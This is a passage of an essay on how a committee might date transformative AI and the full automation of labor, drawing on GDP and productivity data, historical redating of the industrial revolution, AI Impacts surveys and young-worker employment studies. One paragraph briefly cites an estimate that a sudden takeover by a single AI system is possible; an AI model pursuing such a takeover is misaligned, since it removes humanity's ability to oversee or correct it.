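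Much of the disagreement among experts is about how long this gap will be. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement about AI's economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. A committee that published only one date could not show which side was right, but a committee that dated the capability and the onset separately could. If it dated the capability to 2031 and had found no onset by 2045, the people who expected bottlenecks would have been right.

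Like the NBER committee, a committee for AI could first use its threshold to decide whether the transformation happened, then look for the onset. It would also have to publish the date the threshold was crossed, since many forecasts are about that date.

### How historians redated the industrial revolution

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparison with the industrial revolution, but the date given for the start of that revolution has itself changed. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British national income grew by about 0.7 percent a year from 1760 to 1780, 2.1 percent from 1780 to 1801 and 3.1 percent from 1801 to 1831. Their estimates showed a sharp acceleration after 1780, which fitted the economist Walt Rostow's claim that Britain had gone through a "take-off" between 1783 and 1802.

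Nicholas Crafts lowered the estimates in 1985, to about 1.3 percent for 1780–1801 and 2.0 percent for 1801–31. Knick Harley had already argued that the older index of industrial production gave too much weight to cotton. Cotton and iron were growing extremely fast, but they were small industries, and most of the economy was growing slowly. Crafts and Harley defended their lower figures together in 1992.

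The take-off mostly disappears in these figures. Growth picked up gradually over several decades, and income per person grew by only about half a percent a year until around 1830. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that national averages hide how radically some regions, industries and kinds of work had changed. Crafts and Harley did not deny that there had been an industrial revolution, and accepted that British workers had moved out of farming unusually early.

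A dating committee that met in 1970 would probably have put the start of the Industrial Revolution in the 1780s, and by 1985 it would have had to reconsider. The revisions did not cast doubt on the transformation, which had made Britain far richer by 1900. A committee dating transformative AI may likewise need much longer to agree on when the transformation began than to become certain that it happened.

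### How long it takes to detect faster growth

Even with perfect data, ordinary fluctuations can hide a change in growth for years. Suppose world output has been growing by 3 percent a year on average, and growth suddenly rises to 6 percent. Each year's figure also fluctuates around the average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the committee averages growth over *n* years, the fluctuations partly cancel out, and the standard error of the average is 2 ÷ √*n*. The expected distance from the old rate, in standard errors, is

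(6 − 3) ÷ (2 ÷ √*n*) = 1.5 × √*n*

This is 1.5 standard errors after one year, 2.1 after two, 2.6 after three and 3.0 after four. Three standard errors is a strict test, but a committee watching many series would have reason to be strict, because it could easily mistake a lucky run in one of them for a transformation.

Four years is an optimistic estimate, because the calculation assumes that the committee knows exactly what the old growth rate was and when the change began, that a good or bad year is no guide to the next one, and that growth rises all at once. The table changes one assumption at a time.

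| Case | Years until the average is expected to pass three standard errors |
|---|---|
| Sudden rise, all assumptions hold | 4 |
| Committee estimates the old rate from 20 earlier years | 5 |
| Growth rises by 1 point a year for three years | 6 |
| 30 percent of each year's deviation carries over to the next | 7 |
| Growth rises by 0.3 points a year for ten years | 12 |

The gradual cases take longer because the early years, when growth has hardly risen, pull the average down. The wait also depends on luck. In the simplest case, the actual average has only a 50 percent chance of having passed the test after four years, and a committee that wanted a 90 percent chance would have to wait a little over eight years.

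The time needed to detect a change in growth depends mostly on its size. A jump from 3 to 30 percent would be obvious after one year. With the same fluctuations, this method would take a century to detect a rise of 0.6 percentage points, about what Crafts found for Britain after 1780. People living through the industrial revolution could not have dated it from national income figures, even if such figures had existed.

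### Output and productivity in late 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Its second estimate raised this to 4.3 percent, compared with 2.2 percent in the second quarter (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). A revision of 0.9 points could easily mislead a committee looking for the first sign of a change, though it would not matter to one looking for 30 percent growth.

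By the NBER's criteria, growth of 4.3 percent is far from a transformation. It lacks depth, at about a seventh of the 30 percent threshold, and duration, since it covers only one strong quarter. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a survey in which economists' median forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year through 2030, although they were confident that AI would become much more capable. They pointed to earlier technologies such as electrification and the personal computer.

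Part of the current growth also comes from building AI rather than using it. University of Chicago economist Syverson (2026) writes that AI infrastructure was "unmissable" in US investment statistics by 2025. A data center adds to GDP while it is under construction, even if the models it runs never make anyone more productive. A committee would have to separate growth due to construction from growth due to use, or it might mistake a construction boom for the arrival of transformative AI.

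For this reason, productivity is the better indicator. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the quarter alone and average growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019.

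Syverson calculates that an extra 0.7 points a year would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. But productivity grew by almost 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and that boom isn't considered a second industrial revolution. Three times the 2007–2019 rate would be higher still, at 4.5 percent. If productivity fluctuated by 2 points a year, as output does in the example above, the simple test would take more than 70 years to confirm a rise of 0.7 points. With half as much fluctuation, it would still take more than 18.

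Syverson also doubts that AI started the acceleration. The faster trend dates from about mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small. New business formation and job switching had also picked up during the pandemic. AI could still be contributing now, and he thinks this becomes more plausible as the faster growth continues.

Syverson compared sectors to look at diffusion. If AI caused the acceleration in productivity, the acceleration should have been largest in sectors where firms use AI most, such as information, finance and professional services, and smallest in mining, construction, hotels and restaurants. He found a relationship in that direction, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Retail is the main exception, with a large acceleration and little AI use. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong. Syverson admits that leaving it out puts him on "thin statistical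 ice", and a committee should not exclude a sector because it weakens the result.

### Why the statistics may lag

Measured growth could also be slow during a real change. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock explain this with the productivity J-curve. When companies adopt a technology such as AI, they spend money on training staff and redesigning how they work. This is an investment that pays off later, but statisticians normally record the cost without counting the resulting skills and better organization as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later the companies benefit from these improvements, which nobody counts as an input, so measured productivity growth is too high.

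For earlier technologies, the three economists found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade and that the total error could exceed 10 percent. A committee that relied on productivity might therefore date the onset many years too late, and could overstate the size of the change once the curve turned up. Ordinary data revisions would not correct these errors, because statisticians don't collect the missing information.

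GDP has a related gap because it misses free digital services and improvements in quality, according to work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz that Agrawal and colleagues describe. One response is to measure AI separately. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates total US production of AI, including the computing used to train and run models. Spending on that computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and computing capacity grew by more than 200 percent a year. Adjusted for falling prices at a given level of performance and for better algorithms, AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

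A figure like this would pass any test of depth, but a committee that relied on it would repeat the mistake Harley found in the old index of British industry. AI is growing even faster than cotton did and, like cotton, is a small part of the economy. A sector that makes up 1 percent of output and grows by 50 percent adds only half a percentage point to total growth. The figure is useful for tracking the AI industry, and a committee could publish it alongside GDP, but it does not measure diffusion.

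### Research that AI leads

Research should have its own data series, because faster science could transform the world before it shows up in GDP. The most direct data come from AI laboratories' measurements of their own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

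These two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the time, Claude now finishes it instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 74 percent as long, so research is about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed in this way, Claude would have to lead half the work. The calculation is crude, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead and does not finish anything instantly. But it shows why a committee should not treat the share of work as a measure of speed.

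The rise in the index shows impressive depth, but it fails on diffusion and duration, since it covers one company, one field and six months. It also falls short of Karnofsky's description of an AI scientist that needs no human help.

Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells the model it is rating and used its own models to make the ratings. The finding of no sustained doubling is more believable, because a company that wanted to advertise its product would have preferred the opposite result, though a company worried about regulation might not. A committee could use such data if several laboratories reported the same index, fixed the definition of "leads" in advance, and had outsiders rate a sample of the work. It would also want evidence from other fields, such as medicine and materials science, where Jones's bottlenecks are more serious.

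If a committee had met in December 2026, it could safely have ruled that no growth or energy threshold had been reached. It should have left the onset undecided, because the recent acceleration in productivity might turn out to be the beginning of the transformation. In that case, the committee would eventually date the onset to a year that looked ordinary at the time.

### If the date comes too late, or nobody is left to give it

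Critics could object that such a ruling would be useless. If AI can transform the world within a few years, a government that waits four or twelve years for statistical proof will have missed its chance to act. Muehlhauser mentions that the effects of AI could be more or less locked in well before they are realized, so even a prompt ruling on the onset might come after the important decisions. In the worst case, there would be no committee left, since Barnett's population condition could be met in a world where nobody collects statistics.

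An AI dating committee's announcements would probably come too late to guide policy, as the NBER committee's do. Governments would need a separate early-warning indicator for AI, which, like the Sahm rule, would give early signals that are sometimes wrong. They might also take the AI committee's silence as reassurance. Regular statements that distinguish "no" from "not yet decided", like those of the euro area committee, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

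A late ruling can still be useful if it comes before the transformation is complete. If the committee finds that a capability existed in 2031 and productivity began to respond in 2034, people can learn how long the lag was and which forecasters to trust about what comes next. This helps only if the transformation is gradual. Epoch AI thought in 2023 that a sudden takeover by a single system was possible but less than 20 percent likely. The committee would be of no use in that case, and probably no other body that works in hindsight would be either.

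The possibility of extinction also distorts the record of forecasts. Two forecasters might both expect transformative AI in 2040, with one giving humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving it and the other 99 percent. The committee's ruling would make the optimist look better if people survived, and nobody would be left to credit the pessimist if they didn't. A contract that pays out after 2040 has the same flaw, because a buyer who expects to be dead has no use for the money. Instead, the optimist can pay the pessimist now and be repaid if the world is still here on an agreed date, a bet that can be settled without a committee.

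## A trial application: dating the full automation of labor

The full automation of labor has a more precise definition than transformative AI. A committee would only have to find out when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, without comparing anything with the industrial revolution or proving that AI had caused a boom. But most economic statistics are a poor guide to this date, because the definition depends on what machines could do rather than what they are used for. It also covers every occupation, so a single exception can delay the date indefinitely.

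### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The definition comes from AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. The surveys ask about the same ability in two ways, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the exact wording for the 2023 round:

- **High-level machine intelligence** exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
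- **Full automation of labor** is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation qualifies "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

Respondents to both questions are told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any aspect of the work for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member.

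An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in every survey the researchers have forecast that it will arrive much later.

| Survey | 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50 percent chance of full automation of labor | Gap (years) |
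|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The survey team gets these years by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding where the average reaches 50 percent. The 2016 date for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which puts it 122 years away. The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio about the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

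AI Impacts collected that survey's answers in December 2024, so even the newest figures are opinions from almost two years ago. Only about 10 percent of invitees responded, and 1,580 respondents remained in the analysis. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

Grace and colleagues admit that they don't know why the two dates differ so much. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the two questions went to different participants, so few respondents can have contradicted themselves. But the survey team assigned people at random, with 1,714 in one group and 774 in the other, so the second group is very unlikely to have been more skeptical by chance.

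One possible cause is the questions people answered first. Before reaching the main question, the full-automation group had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore all had in mind an occupation they considered hard to automate. The most popular choice was computer and mathematical work, which includes AI research, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56.

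Respondents may also have misread the question. Grace and colleagues suggest that some people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or gave the year when employers would use the machines, despite the instruction. Finally, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference could explain part of the gap, but it could explain all 69 years only if respondents thought a lasting collapse of research was quite likely.

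The order of the questions and the misreadings seem more plausible explanations, since the way questions were presented also had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers put the same milestone 34 years away.

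AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both wordings and gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Combining them makes sense if both questions are about the same event. A dating committee would have to take the same view and apply one date to both. If it chose 2060, the 2023 tasks forecast would be 13 years too early and the occupations forecast 56 years too late.

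### What machines could do and what employers do

The NBER committee's six measures record actual economic activity, such as hiring, production and sales, whereas full automation of labor is defined by what machines could do. Of the three dates a committee might give for transformative AI, only the capability date applies here, because the definition is met even if no employer ever buys a machine.

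Labor statistics can therefore mislead in both directions. Suppose a machine can do everything a hospital pharmacist does for less money, but hospitals keep their pharmacists because of insurance rules. The occupation is automatable, but its employment hasn't changed. Or suppose supermarkets replace their cashiers with machines that customers find slower and more annoying. Employment collapses, but the occupation does not qualify as automatable because the machines are cheaper but not better.

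The definition covers machines that nobody has built, since Grace and colleagues ask whether machines "could be built" for any occupation. They were more specific about individual tasks, which count as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could choose to get AI to do them and succeed within a year. A committee could apply this test to occupations, and hindsight would make it easier to apply. If a company unveiled a roofing robot in 2048 that took ten months to develop from parts and software on sale since 2044, the committee could date the automation of roofing to 2044.

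The phrase "more cheaply" causes a different problem, because machines can change wages. Suppose accountants earn $40 an hour and a machine does their work for $30. Competition from the machine then pushes their pay down to $25. The machine is no longer cheaper, so under a literal reading accounting is no longer automatable, and the committee would have to withdraw a date. It could avoid this by comparing the cost of machines with wages in a fixed year, adjusted for inflation.

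### Employment, adoption and tests of paid work

If employers replaced most of their workers with machines, total employment would eventually fall, and so would the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. But recessions and early retirement also reduce employment, and the labor share can fall because a few large firms become more profitable. Neither figure could confirm the milestone in any case, because machines that had replaced nine in ten workers might still be unable to do the work of the tenth.

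The Census Bureau's survey is more direct, since firms report whether they use AI. The share using it rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026. At that pace, every firm would use AI by 2039. A committee could learn very little from that date, because the survey counts a bakery that drafts its emails with a chatbot the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department. Even universal use wouldn't show that labor had been fully automated, since nearly all firms use computers and most of them still have employees.

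Tests of AI on real jobs come closest to the definition, because they measure ability whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and checked whether a reasonable client would accept the results. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. That score is too old to describe the agents of late 2026, but the method is a good one for a committee to copy.

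Even a perfect score on such a test would leave two large gaps in the evidence. The projects are all remote, so the index cannot cover nurses, plumbers or cooks. Freelance projects also have a clear brief and an end, whereas employees may have to work out what needs doing, deal with the same colleagues for years and take responsibility when something goes wrong. A committee would need trials lasting months in ordinary workplaces, covering hundreds of occupations. These would be expensive, and employers would have to agree to them.

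### Young workers in exposed jobs

Since such trials hardly exist, people look for early signs of automation in employment data. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP on millions of US workers. It sorts occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work AI could do or help with, and compares how employment has changed in each age group.

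Their August 2026 update covers data through June and finds no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 percent gap is relative to less exposed peers, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of the young workers lost their jobs. If employment among those peers had grown by 25 percent, a 19 percent gap would mean that employment in exposed jobs had grown by about 1 percent. Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13 and 16 percent using a different measure, so the three figures can't be read as a trend. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has widened steadily since they first documented it in August 2025.

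Critics soon offered other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), although the original study had tried to control for other economic shocks. The most serious alternative explanation is remote work. Beginners may be harder to train and supervise remotely, and the jobs that people can do from home are largely the computer-based jobs that AI can help with. Researchers who consider only AI may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to it.

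Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring. They used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the two effects separately, each appeared to reduce junior hiring. They then estimated both together, which in effect compares occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in their exposure to AI. The effect of remote work remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

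The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter post about the study, notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The economist Joshua Mask reached a similar conclusion by studying pay. According to Temple University (2026), he found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than other new workers, but he found no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI.

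This is good evidence that ChatGPT did not start the decline, but weaker evidence about what happened later. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, while the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026, long after the main shift to remote work. It is also hard to separate the effects of two causes statistically when they affect mostly the same jobs. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, but these also began in 2022, so they fit either explanation.

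Forked Lightning suggests that both may be right, because remote work turned routine junior tasks into tasks a machine could take over. If so, the 19 percent could not be divided neatly between the two, however much data were available.

A committee dating full automation should not rely on this kind of evidence, even if economists settle the dispute. A firm may hire fewer beginners because its senior staff get more done with AI, even if AI cannot do a beginner's whole job.

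### Eight hundred occupations

An invented example shows how much the date of full automation depends on the word "every". Suppose a committee lists 800 occupations in 2026 and tests machines on all of them each year. Machines can do half of them in 2035, 90 percent in 2042 and 99 percent in 2055. By 2070 they can do five of the last eight, but they can never do the other three.

| Threshold | Occupations needed | Date |
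|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 400 | 2035 |
| 90 percent | 720 | 2042 |
| 99 percent | 792 | 2055 |
| 100 percent | 800 | Never |

Given the same machines, a forecast of full automation by 2045 is right if the threshold is 90 percent, ten years too early if it is 99 percent, and will never come true if "full" means all 800. Some respondents to the 2023 survey answered "never" or "infinity" to questions about timing, and Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years.

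High thresholds are also more sensitive to mistakes. Between 2035 and 2042, machines master about 46 occupations a year, but between 2042 and 2055 they master fewer than six. Suppose the committee has wrongly passed eight occupations, or 1 percent of the list. The true date is then only about two months later at the 50 percent threshold, but about a year and a half later at 90 percent. At 100 percent, a mistake about one occupation decides whether the milestone has happened at all.

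Counting occupations equally could mislead people too. If the 80 occupations left in 2042 include nursing, childcare and the building trades, they might employ a quarter of all workers. Machines could then do 90 percent of occupations but only 75 percent of jobs. The last eight occupations might employ one worker in a thousand, and few people would care that they were delaying the date. The committee could publish both percentages, weighting the second by employment in 2026.

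The strict threshold has the advantage of making a "no" easy to justify, because the committee needs only one occupation that machines cannot do. In December 2026 it could safely rule that full automation had not arrived, and electricians alone would probably be reason enough. In 2023 the researchers expected it to take 17 years before AI could wire a new home.

### Jobs that only a person may do

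Some of the last occupations left might be ones that people do not want machines to hold. Under the AI Impacts wording, respondents should ignore only the aspects of a job that favor a human. A judge's authority may have to belong to a person, but a committee could still test whether a machine weighs evidence and writes judgments better than judges do.

This is harder to apply to preferences. Patients may prefer a human therapist because they value talking to a person, which the committee should ignore, or because the machine is worse at therapy, which the committee should take into account. For therapy by text message, the committee could arrange a blind trial. If patients do equally well with both and are equally satisfied until they learn which therapist was a machine, they prefer the human only for being human. Nobody could run that trial for a nursery teacher, so the committee would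 have to use its judgment.

The committee should decide which legal restrictions count when it draws up its list, and ignore later ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which AI researchers were told to ignore tasks that are "legally or culturally restricted to humans". If a committee applied that rule to whatever laws were in force, a government could meet the definition of full automation by banning machines from the remaining jobs. In the example, a law passed in 2070 that reserved the last three occupations for people would change the date from "never" to 2070.

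### Occupations that appear or vanish

The list would go out of date. Suppose that by 2055, machines can do 792 of the 800 occupations on the original list, or 99 percent. Suppose also that 100 of those 792 have vanished and 60 new occupations have appeared, of which machines can do 20. Machines can then do 712 of the 760 occupations on the current list, or about 94 percent.

Both figures are reasonable measures. The figure based on the original list shows the share of 2026 work that machines have mastered, and its meaning stays the same over time. The figure based on the current list shows how much work people still do better than machines. If new occupations keep appearing, the first figure could reach 100 percent while almost everybody has a job.

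The original list is better for settling a forecast, because a forecast needs a fixed target. The 2019 survey did something similar when it took its tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and compared machines with the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The committee could still report on the current list separately. It would also have to keep testing machines on occupations that had vanished, since a job can disappear simply because nobody wants its product anymore.

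### Whether partial thresholds would work better

The 2019 survey set its threshold at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, so a single task that machines cannot do would not keep the threshold from being met. But a partial threshold has to be defined by either tasks or occupations. Suppose every occupation consists of ten tasks and machines can do nine of the ten in each. They can then do 90 percent of all tasks but not one complete occupation. At 100 percent the two counts agree, so the difference between tasks and occupations should not have produced a 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey.

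Thresholds with a near deadline are even more useful. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people whether AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030. More than half of Anthropic staff expected this, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Both groups could be right, because they have different jobs. But somebody could check these forecasts in 2030 by testing a sample of those jobs, while a forecast of full automation for 2116 can't be checked within the lifetime of most people who make it.

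Dating the 25, 50 and 75 percent thresholds first would also give the committee experience. Outsiders could check its methods, and the committee could correct them before the more controversial rulings. It would also have a few precedents, though far fewer than the NBER's 34 recessions.

Partial thresholds leave out the last few percent, which may matter most if they include supervising or repairing the machines. A world where people are still needed for one job in a hundred may be very different from one where they aren't needed at all. The committee should therefore also keep the strict definition and answer "not yet" until it is met. For most forecasts, though, a date for 90 percent of a published list would be far more useful. AI Impacts could add that question to its next survey, and a committee could eventually score the answers.
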